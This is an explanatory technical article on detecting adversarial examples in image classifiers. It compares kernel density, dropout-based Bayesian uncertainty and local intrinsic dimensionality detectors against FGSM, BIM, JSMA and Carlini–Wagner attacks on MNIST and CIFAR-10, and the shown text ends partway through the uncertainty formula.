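# Detecting adversarial examples with local intrinsic dimensionality, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty

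## Adversarial examples, the attacks used, and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change is often too small for a person to see, but the network switches from the right label to a wrong one, such as "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could make one from every image they tried, on every network they studied.

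By 2017, according to Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and researchers had turned to the more modest aim of detecting and rejecting them. Three detectors from that period leave the trained network unchanged and look for signs of an adversarial input in its internal features. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed two of them. Kernel density measures how close an input lies to training examples of the class that the network predicts, and Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the prediction varies when units of the network are dropped at random. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) added local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of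 neighbours grows as the search around the input widens.

### The classifier and the images

The classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks. Their input is an image, represented as a grid of pixel values that both papers scale to between 0 and 1. The early layers slide small grids of learned weights across the image, so a local pattern such as an edge produces the same response wherever it appears. Pooling layers shrink the result, typically by keeping the strongest response in each patch. In the last few layers, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For a given image, each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) produces a list of numbers called its activations. The detectors use these activations as features.

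The network ends by computing one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Because of the exponentials, a class whose logit is 10 higher than the runner-up's gets about 22,000 times the runner-up's probability. Two predictions can therefore both round to 100% even if the winning logit's lead is much larger in one than in the other.

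Most of the results come from two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. The networks used by Ma and colleagues correctly labelled 99.29% of normal MNIST test images and 84.56% of CIFAR-10 ones, while those used by Feinman and colleagues scored 98.7% and 82.6%. Both CIFAR-10 networks were well below the best accuracy, which Carlini and Wagner put at 95%.

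### Measuring the change

Papers measure the size of an adversarial change in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed. Two changes with about the same L2 distance can have very different L∞ distances. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning eight black pixels white also gives an L2 distance of about 2.8, but an L∞ distance of 1. None of these measures matches what people see very well, and *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) calls the preference for L∞ reasonable but arbitrary.

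### The attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Training a network means lowering a loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker turns this round. Holding the network's parameters θ fixed, he computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

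x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The L∞ distance is then at most ε, and the attack takes only one step. Such a small step can do damage because the effects of changing many pixels add up. If a single unit multiplies n pixels by weights of average size m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's output by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got one of their networks to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

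Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its positive and negative effects on the network's output mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on small MNIST networks. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel produced 100% error on the network they were made for, while Gaussian noise of that size produced between 2.2% and 2.6%. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly.

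The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step many times at a small step size, clipping the image after each step so that it stays within a fixed distance of the original. Two versions, which differ in when they stop, have become standard in this literature. BIM-a stops at the first misclassification, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes. BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps (50 in the experiments of Ma and colleagues), even after the image is misclassified, and ends well inside the wrong class.

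The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes an image two pixels at a time until the network predicts a class chosen by the attacker. At each step, it finds the pair of pixels that will most raise the network's output for that class while lowering the outputs for the others, and changes both by a large amount. The attack leaves most of the image untouched but can completely change the pixels it selects.

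The remaining attack comes from Carlini and Wagner, who set it out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016); the LID paper calls it Opt. It treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Write Zₜ for the logit of the target class and Zₒ for the largest logit among all the other classes. In its L2 form the attack looks for the image x′ that solves

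minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Zₒ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second pushes it into the target class. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds it by trial. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary.

The attack confidence κ sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed its strongest rival's. With κ = 0, the second term reaches its floor as soon as the two logits are equal. The optimiser can then improve the objective only by shrinking the change, so the network only just misclassifies the final image. With κ = 20, the target must lead by 20 logit units before the second term reaches its floor, which usually takes a larger change. Examples at κ = 0 generally lie close to the decision boundary and high-confidence ones lie further from it, as *Unreasonable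 Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes. A detector that in effect recognises closeness to a boundary could therefore do very well at κ = 0 and badly at higher values. Ma and colleagues ran their attacks at default settings and left variation in attack confidence to future work.

The table gives the average size of the changes that Feinman and colleagues measured for each attack. They used the L0 form of the C&W attack, which limits the number of changed pixels.

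| Attack | When it stops | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | after one step | 6.22 | 2.74 |
| BIM-a | at the first misclassification | 2.62 | 0.48 |
| BIM-b | after a fixed number of steps, well past misclassification | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| JSMA | when the network predicts the target class | 5.00 | 3.45 |
| C&W (L0 form) | when the optimisation ends | 4.71 | 2.70 |

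Several of these attacks are fairly coarse. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the L2 form of the C&W attack needed a mean change of only 2.05. They used a different network, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a change of 6.22 is easier to detect than one of 2.05. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on FGSM or JSMA alone because most defences that detect those two attacks fail against stronger ones.

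### Where adversarial examples lie

All three detectors assume that adversarial changes move an image off the data manifold, a surface near which natural images lie. Researchers commonly suppose that such a surface exists and has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Almost none of the ways to set 784 pixels, for example, look like a digit. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, and may turn a 3 into an 8. An adversarial change does not alter what the picture shows, so Feinman and colleagues reason that it must push the image off the surface, into a region where the network has seen no data. They present this as an intuition and a working assumption.

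Researchers disagree about where off the surface adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they occupy scattered pockets, each so improbable that it never turns up in a test set, yet so densely spread that nearly every image has one next to it. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. This explains how a network can score well on test images and fail on images right beside them, but not why training would produce such pockets.

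Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples lie in broad contiguous regions. When they moved an image along the FGSM direction, the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε. Broad regions also help explain transfer, where an example made on one network often works against another. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to have tiny pockets in the same places, but they could easily learn similar weights and so share a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the regions with the argument above that small changes add up across an image's many pixels because networks behave too much like linear functions.

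Tanay and Griffin rejected both the pockets explanation and the linear one. They pointed out that the linear explanation fails because adding pixels makes the ordinary signal grow along with the adversarial one, so the ratio between the two stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, more than 50 times as many pixels, the change needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. They also built two artificial classes of images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly and had no adversarial examples, because the only way to change its answer was to turn the black half visibly white.

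In their own account, the boundary between two classes separates them cleanly where the data are, but it also extends beyond the data manifold, where it can lie close to the manifold and tilt at a shallow angle to it. A short step off the manifold in the right direction then crosses the boundary. In a high-dimensional space, a random step almost never points in that direction, which is consistent with the networks' tolerance of noise.

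These accounts lead to different predictions for a detector. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the altered image has left its own class's manifold but is still far from that of the wrong class, a density score should expose it. If it lies close to both manifolds and to a decision boundary, a density score may miss it, and the network's uncertainty has a better chance of exposing it. If it lies in a pocket beside the wrong class's manifold and far from any boundary, they expect detection to be hard. Ma and colleagues build on the view that adversarial regions are contiguous and lie near the data. An image just off a manifold should then have neighbours from more than one manifold, and together those neighbours should span more dimensions than any single manifold does.

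Researchers had not settled on an explanation for adversarial examples when the detectors appeared. As late as 2021, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* listed half a dozen existing explanations, argued that none was both simple and testable by experiment, and proposed another. The geometry is best treated as motivation for the three scores, and how well they work has to be measured.

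### The procedure the detectors share

The researchers first train the classifier normally and make no further changes to it. They discard the test images it misclassifies, because an attacker has no reason to alter an image the network already gets wrong. They make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each remaining image, then pass all three versions through the network and compute one or more scores from the features.

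A detector with a single score flags every input on the suspicious side of a threshold. When there are several scores, such as density and uncertainty, or one LID value per layer, logistic regression combines them. It multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the input is adversarial.

Fitting those weights takes labelled examples, which qualifies the results. Feinman and colleagues describe their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". This is true of the two scores, which need only normal training data, but less so of the combined detector, because they fitted its logistic regression to adversarial examples from all four attack methods they later tested. In their main comparison, Ma and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack, whereas a real defender would rarely know in advance which attack to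 expect.

The noisy copy is a control. Without it, a detector could score well just by detecting that an image had been altered, and it would then reject every grainy photograph. Networks usually classify images with random noise correctly. Feinman and colleagues' MNIST network correctly labelled 97.2% of the noisy digits, against 98.7% of the clean ones. Because rejecting noisy images would discard many correct classifications, they go into the negative class with the normal images, as inputs that a detector should let through.

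For a fair control, the noise must be as large as the changes the attack makes. Feinman and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every pixel for FGSM and BIM, scaled so that its average L2 size matches that of the adversarial changes. JSMA and their form of the C&W attack push a few pixels to their extreme values, so for these attacks they set the same number of randomly chosen pixels to black or white. Ma and colleagues do the same for JSMA and use Gaussian noise for the other attacks.

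### ROC curves, AUC and false alarms

Any threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags (the true positive rate) against the share of negatives that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

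A detector's AUC depends on which images count as negatives. If half are normal and half are noisy, the AUC is the average of the AUCs against each kind. A reported 85% could therefore mean 95% against normal images and 75% against noisy ones.

An AUC below 50% means that the score separates adversarial examples from ordinary inputs in the wrong direction, rating the adversarial ones as less suspicious. Ma and colleagues trained an uncertainty detector on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, where adversarial images are the more uncertain ones, and tested it on BIM-b. The AUC was 2.65%. When they trained the same kind of detector on BIM-b itself, the AUC was 97.32%, almost exactly 100% minus the first result, because the logistic regression had learned to treat low uncertainty as the sign of an attack. A defender could therefore fix the first detector by reversing its score, but only if they knew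 which attack to expect.

A high AUC also doesn't show how well a detector works at a threshold someone would actually use. For example, a detector that catches 80% of attacks with no false alarms and guesses at random on the rest has an AUC of 90%. So does one that catches no attacks until its threshold is loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary inputs, and then catches every attack. Only the first is useful to someone who can't tolerate false alarms on 10% of ordinary inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

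False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are right. If it flagged 1% of ordinary inputs instead, about 48% of its alarms would be right. In the test sets of Ma and colleagues, a third of the images are adversarial, so about 82% of the alarms would be right even for a detector with the 10% false alarm rate. AUC does not change with the share of attacks, so it does not reflect this difference.

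### What the attacker knows

Every attack described above uses the classifier's own gradients, so the attacker has full access to the classifier. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this access from what the attacker knows about the detector. An unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and tries to fool only the classifier. This is the weakest kind of attacker, and nearly all the detection scores in the papers that introduced the three methods were measured against it.

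The detector-aware attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool both it and the classifier with the same input. The attacker usually adds a term to the optimisation problem that penalises a suspicious detector score. Designing this term well takes skill, and Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often makes a defence look far stronger than it is. A failed attack of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the detector is sound.

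An attacker with partial knowledge falls between the two. He knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. He trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that, hoping the resulting examples will also fool the original. Examples usually need larger changes to transfer in this way. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits on a network trained on one half of MNIST and tested them on another network trained on the other half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, and 43% after the changes were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel.

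## Kernel density in the last hidden layer

To compute the kernel density (KD) of an input x, write t for the class that the network predicts for it, Xₜ for the set of training examples of class t, and φ(x) for the list of activations that x produces in the last hidden layer. In the detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed, the score is

KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over every training example xᵢ in Xₜ. Each of them contributes a number between 0 and 1. The contribution is 1 if its features coincide with those of the input and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, so an example several times further away than the bandwidth σ counts for almost nothing. The average is high when x sits among many examples of class t and low when it is far from all of them. The detector flags x when the density falls below a threshold. In practice, Feinman and colleagues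 put the threshold on the negative logarithm of the density, which keeps the same order but spreads out the very small values.

The defender runs the training images through the network once and stores their features. For each new input, the defender then computes the distance from its features to those of every training image in one class, which on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 distances.

### Why this layer and this class

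The Gaussian kernel uses straight-line distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images in pixel space. Two photographs of the same truck, one shifted slightly sideways, can differ in almost every pixel. Feinman and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that a network's deeper layers flatten, or "unwrap", the curved surfaces on which each class lies. They chose the last hidden layer, which has a manageable number of dimensions, because they expected the surfaces to be simplest there.

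The layer also feeds directly into the logits, so an attack cannot change the prediction without changing these features. The change may not look suspicious, though. The network predicts class t throughout a region of feature space, and the training examples of class t occupy only part of it. An adversarial example classified as t must land in that region, but it could land in an empty part or among the training examples. The detector depends on adversarial examples landing in an empty part much more often.

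Comparing x only with the class that the network predicts makes the test stricter. If an attacker alters a 3 so that the network classifies it as an 8, a score averaged over all the training digits could still be high because of the 3s still near the image. A score computed only from the 8s excludes those 3s. The true label is unknown at test time, so the defender has no better class to use.

### The bandwidth

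If a class has only three training examples, one input might lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from them, and another at distances 2, 2.5 and 3. With σ = 1, the first input has a density of about 0.39 and the second about 0.007, a ratio of more than 50. With σ = 5, the densities are about 0.93 and 0.78, and the contrast almost disappears.

The smaller contrast would not by itself lower the detector's AUC, which depends only on how the score ranks the inputs. But changing the bandwidth can also change the ranking. For example, suppose one input is at distance 0.5 from one training example and distance 4 from two others, while a second input is at distance 2 from all three. The first input has the higher density with σ = 1 (0.26 against 0.02) but the lower density with σ = 5 (0.68 against 0.85).

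When σ is very small, the closest training example dominates the sum, so the density ranks inputs by the distance to their nearest neighbour. When σ is very large, each term is close to 1 − d²/σ², where d is the distance. The density then ranks inputs of the same predicted class by their distance from the centre of that class, and any finer structure in the data is lost.

Feinman and colleagues note that the bandwidth σ is commonly chosen to maximise the likelihood of the training data. If σ is too small, the density estimate is spiky, with gaps between training points, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps. More training data allows a smaller bandwidth. Ma and colleagues, who used kernel density as a baseline for their LID detector, instead tried a range of values below 10 and kept the one with the highest average AUC over five attacks. The best bandwidth was 3.79 on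 MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They found that kernel density's AUC varied more with its bandwidth than LID's did with the number of neighbours.

Tuning the bandwidth this way requires examples of the attacks to be detected, which a real defender might not have. The tuned value also doesn't carry over to another network. Doubling every activation in the last hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them would leave all the predictions unchanged, but it would double every distance and therefore the right value of σ.

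### Which adversarial examples density misses

Density works well in only one of the three situations that Feinman and colleagues distinguish. If an adversarial example is still far from the wrong class, its distances to that class's training examples are large, like the 2, 2.5 and 3 above, so its density is low. An example near the wrong class may have a normal density, whether it is beside a decision boundary or in a pocket far from one. The formula uses only distances to one class and no information about the boundary, so it cannot distinguish these two positions from each other or from the position of an ordinary image.

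Kernel density also does not reflect how a point's neighbours are arranged. Ma and colleagues constructed a normal point and an adversarial point, each with 50 neighbours and a kernel density of 0.92 at a bandwidth of 0.2. The two points differ in how their neighbours spread out, which is what LID measures.

### Does density fall in practice?

As a first check, Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST digits through a BIM attack. At each step they computed the image's density under its true class and under the class the network would eventually predict. The true-class density fell while the other rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the network's prediction changed. They took this as support for their view that the attack moves an image off the manifold of its own class and towards, but not onto, that of the wrong class.

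The curves are better evidence that adversarial examples move towards the wrong class than that they stop short of it. The density is still rising when the label changes, and these few examples don't rule out that it could keep rising until the image looked like an ordinary member of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues tested this more directly with a larger comparison. For every attack, they counted how often the adversarial example had a lower density than the original image, and how often it had a lower density than a noisy copy of that image.

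| Attack | MNIST: lower than original | MNIST: lower than noisy copy | CIFAR-10: lower than original | CIFAR-10: lower than noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 90.0% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| BIM-a | 98.0% | 98.7% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| BIM-b | 90.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 96.5% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| C&W (L0 form) | 98.4% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |

These figures would be around 50% if the attacks had no systematic effect on density. They are all far above that on MNIST. They vary more on CIFAR-10, where about three in ten FGSM examples had at least as high a density as their originals.

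The BIM-b row shows that, on CIFAR-10, this attack's examples were farther from the wrong class's training examples than BIM-a's and easier to detect. This is surprising because BIM-b runs well past the decision boundary, which might be expected to bring its examples closer to that training data. A plausible explanation is that the attack pushed the features past the training examples, into a part of the wrong class's region where the network is very confident but there is no training data.

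These are comparisons within pairs, which are easier than detection because a detector receives one image at a time, without the original. If ordinary images vary a lot in density, an attack can lower the density of nearly every image and still leave most of them within the normal range.

### The contrary result on CIFAR-10

A few months later, Carlini and Wagner reimplemented the detector and tested it against the L2 form of their own attack, which did not take the detector into account. The detector caught the adversarial examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of them had a higher density than the original image. At most 7.6% did in Feinman and colleagues' experiment with the L0 form. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the method "cannot work on CIFAR".

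The two experiments differed in several ways, most obviously in the attack. Feinman and colleagues' L0 attack changed CIFAR-10 images by a mean L2 distance of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed only about 0.2, judging by the figures they give. A change more than ten times smaller would plausibly be harder to detect.

Later results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues also used the L2 attack, with a mean change of 0.37 on CIFAR-10, and kernel density still reached an AUC of 91.35%. The choice of a target class probably does not matter much either. The code for the LID paper, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), sets the attack to aim at a chosen class with an attack confidence of 0, and the version that Feinman and colleagues describe also has a target class.

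The network may also explain why the detector failed. Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. It classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the plainer networks in the other two experiments stayed below 85%. But in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) ran kernel density on a ResNet with about 93% accuracy, and the detector had an AUC of 95.3% against the L2 attack. So neither this general type of network nor its higher accuracy is enough to make the detector fail.

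The difference between measuring success in pairs and by AUC can't explain the gap. Suppose 80% of adversarial examples have a higher density than their own originals. A detector that flags low densities does best if the other 20% fall below every normal image, while the 80% come from the least dense originals and lie only just above them. The 20% are then less dense than the normal image in every comparison, and the 80% are less dense in 60% of comparisons on average, which gives an AUC of 68%. Pang and colleagues' 95.3% is far above that limit, so density must have behaved differently on their network.

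The remaining possible explanations are the bandwidth, σ, and details of how each group trained its network. Carlini and Wagner give no value for σ in their account of the test. Ma and colleagues' best value for CIFAR-10 was about a fifteenth of their best value for MNIST, so a setting that works well on one dataset could be badly wrong on the other. Pang and colleagues used a σ of about 1.96 for their ordinarily trained ResNet. The bandwidth is probably the best explanation available, but it remains a guess until someone repeats Carlini and Wagner's test at several bandwidths.

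Carlini and Wagner explain the difference between the datasets by describing the detector as in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and they point out that a closely related method had already proved effective at defending MNIST. This fits the formula's behaviour at small bandwidths, but it explains the success on MNIST better than it explains why density should rise on CIFAR-10. Their result shows that the detector can fail badly on CIFAR-10 even when nobody is trying to fool it, though not that it always will.

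Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the kernel density detector evaded it with a mean L2 change of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for fooling the classifier alone. An attacker with partial knowledge, who had only the 5% of the training data that the defender had left out, succeeded with changes of the same size.

### Retraining the network to make density more useful

Pang and colleagues kept the kernel density detector but changed how the network learns its features. Their approach therefore loses one advantage of the original method, which works on an already trained network.

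Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. For an image of a truck, a network that gives 91% to "truck" and 9% to "car" has the same loss as one that gives 91% to "truck" and 1% to each of the other nine classes. Pang and colleagues wanted the network to spread the remaining probability evenly, as in the second case, for every normal image.

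They argue from the geometry of the last hidden layer, where the points that give all the wrong classes equal logits form a low-dimensional surface. If normal images lie close to that surface, a detector can accept a thin region around it and reject everything else. An attacker who raises the logit of only one wrong class leaves this region. To stay exactly on the surface, the attacker has to raise the logits of all the wrong classes together, so they all reach the true class's logit at the same time. With ten classes, the network then gives each class a probability of 10%, and this low confidence reveals the attack. The attacker must therefore either make a larger change or accept a low-confidence prediction.

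An obvious way to get such features is label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target that reserves a little probability for the wrong classes. The drawback is that the network learns to aim at, say, 91% for the true class when it should aim at 100%. Pang and colleagues avoid this with reverse cross-entropy, which works in two steps:

1. Train the network on reversed labels. With ten classes, the target is 0 for the true class and 1/9 for each of the others, so the network learns to give the true class the lowest probability and to treat the wrong classes alike.
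2. Flip the sign of all the logits before the softmax. The true class now has the highest probability, and the wrong classes remain nearly equal.

They prove that both properties improve as the reversed network's outputs get closer to their training targets. With L classes, if those outputs are within α of their targets, the final outputs are within α(L−1)² of the correct labels, and the outputs for any two wrong classes differ by at most 2α²(L−1)². For ten classes and α = 0.001, these limits are 0.081 and about 0.00016. The second limit shrinks with the square of α, while under ordinary training or label smoothing the corresponding difference shrinks only in proportion to α.

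Reverse training had almost no effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer ResNet misclassified 7.02% of test images after reverse training and 7.13% after ordinary training. For a 56-layer ResNet, the figures were 6.60% and 6.49%. The table gives the AUC of kernel density on the 32-layer network against an unaware attacker.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy |
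|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| BIM | 90.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| JSMA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| C&W | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| C&W with κ = 10 | 91.1% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 91.8% |

In the last row, raising the attack confidence to 10 cut the original detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 75.4%, and an attacker can do this without knowing anything about the detector. Reverse training recovered most of the loss. High confidence alone does not defeat the density detector, since the classifier was also more confident on the CIFAR-10 BIM examples than on normal images, and the detector separated the two perfectly. The C&W attack changes the image as little as it can while reaching the required confidence, which may be why the density of its examples is less unusual.

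The negatives here are normal images only. Pang and colleagues tested noisy images separately, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with random changes of up to 0.04 per pixel. On the ordinarily trained network, the noisy images had clearly different densities from normal ones and overlapped with the JSMA and high-confidence C&W examples. The original detector would have to reject many noisy but correctly classified images to catch those attacks on that network. After reverse training, noisy and normal images had similar densities, and the attacks had different densities from both.

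Pang and colleagues also claim that an attacker who knows about the detector can evade the retrained version only with changes that people can easily see. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other claims. They counted an attack as successful if the adversarial example had a higher density than half of the training images. By that standard, 77% of attempts on MNIST failed after reverse training, compared with 1% before. But a detector with that threshold would reject half of the training images. At any threshold low enough to be practical, some of the failed attempts might pass.

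On CIFAR-10, only 12% of attempts failed even by this demanding standard. The mean change roughly tripled, from 1.26 to 3.89 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or from about 0.27 to 0.85 in the L2 distance used for the other experiments. Carlini and Wagner describe changes averaging 1.1 on CIFAR-10 as "entirely imperceptible", so a change of 0.85 is probably not obvious to the eye. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) nevertheless repeats the claim that examples which fool both classifier and detector are usually visibly distorted.

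Pang and colleagues also set the detector-aware attack to produce more confident misclassifications (κ = 5), and none of its examples reached the required density. They infer that evading a confidence check and a density check together is difficult. That may be right, but the failure could also mean that this particular attack is poor at optimizing for two goals. The attack failed just as completely on the ordinarily trained network, so the result is not evidence for reverse training.

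Fewer than 15% of the adversarial examples made on the 32-layer CIFAR-10 network fooled the 56-layer one. The detector's AUC on transferred examples was 75.0% when both networks had ordinary training and 84.9% when both had reverse training.

### Density in later detectors

Later methods also compare an input with stored features, but in different ways. One is Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-NN, which *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes as a density estimate from the nearest neighbours in several layers. Deep k-NN uses a number of neighbours, k, instead of a bandwidth. It then compares the result with those for a stored set of ordinary images and reports a p-value, which is low when few of them look as unusual as the input. A defender can therefore set the threshold without adversarial examples.

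*Protego* (2025), a detector for vision transformers, repeats the premise behind kernel density that adversarial examples lie outside the manifold of normal data. Vision transformers are a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Protego* also presents dropout uncertainty as a way to catch the adversarial examples that density misses.

Estimating where the data lie remains difficult when features have many dimensions and there are many classes. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares a detector built on ResNet features with LID and with a method based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class after allowing for the directions in which the class naturally varies. The new detector did worse than the Mahalanobis method in harder settings, such as C&W attacks on CIFAR-100,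 a dataset with 100 classes. The paper suggests this is probably because the detector's estimates of how the features vary together become unstable there. Kernel density avoids that estimate by using one bandwidth in every direction, but it still needs enough examples of each class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the bandwidth has to be larger and the density estimate for each class is coarser.

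## Uncertainty measured with dropout

Kernel density cannot show whether an input lies close to a decision boundary, so Feinman and colleagues proposed a second score meant to detect this. The defender randomly alters the network several times, runs the same input through each altered version, and records how much the output varies. The output should vary for an image just past a boundary, even if the density around it looks normal.

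The alterations come from dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, which happens when a network fits the peculiarities of its training images too closely. During training, each unit in a chosen layer has a fixed chance, often 50%, of having its output set to zero, with a new random draw for every image. Because any unit may be missing, the network learns to rely on many units. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and scale down the weights to compensate for the extra active units, but a defender who wants to measure uncertainty leaves it on.

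### Why dropout counts as Bayesian

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights. This distribution starts as a prior, which is assumed before seeing any data, and is updated with the training data to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. Plausible settings of the weights mostly produce similar outputs for inputs in regions with plenty of training data, but their outputs can differ for inputs far from the data. The spread of these outputs measures the model's uncertainty.

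A model can be uncertain about an input even when its softmax probability is high. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a single fitted function that keeps rising beyond the training data. Far from that data, the softmax turns the function's value into a probability of 1, although other functions that fit the data equally well would give different results there.

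Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a realistic network. Gal and Ghahramani's argument is that dropout training finds an approximation to it, for a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process:

1. Replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q. To draw a network from q, take one fixed matrix of weights per layer and set random columns to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the units that feed those columns.
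2. Choose the fixed matrices so that q comes as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
3. Write out the quantity to minimise. It has two parts: the error on the training data, averaged over the random zeroing, and a penalty on large weights that comes from the prior.
4. Estimate the average error with one random draw per training image. The result is the usual dropout loss with weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights.

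Training a network in this way therefore fits q, and each run with dropout on uses a sample from q. The average output over T runs estimates the Bayesian prediction, and the variance over the runs, plus a constant 1/τ for noise in the data, estimates its uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani give τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is the prior's length scale, N is the number of training examples and λ is the weight decay strength.

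The equivalence holds for networks with dropout before every layer of weights. Feinman and colleagues applied dropout only after the last pooling layer and after the fully connected layers that follow, so the convolutional layers were the same in every run. They also trained without weight decay, which makes 1/τ zero and simplifies the score. But this also removes the penalty in step 3, and the formula can then match the network only if the data have no noise or the prior is extreme.

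Even if a network meets every condition, its q is only the best approximation of its kind and may still be far from the posterior. The size of the variance also depends on the dropout rate, which the researchers set to 0.5 in these networks. The derivation gives a reason to expect high uncertainty away from the training data, but it does not cover adversarial examples. The detector works only if adversarial examples lie away from the training data and q is accurate enough to give them high uncertainty.

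### The score

Write ŷᵢ for the list of class probabilities from run i and ȳ for the average of these lists. The Bayesian uncertainty (BU) of an input x is

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ

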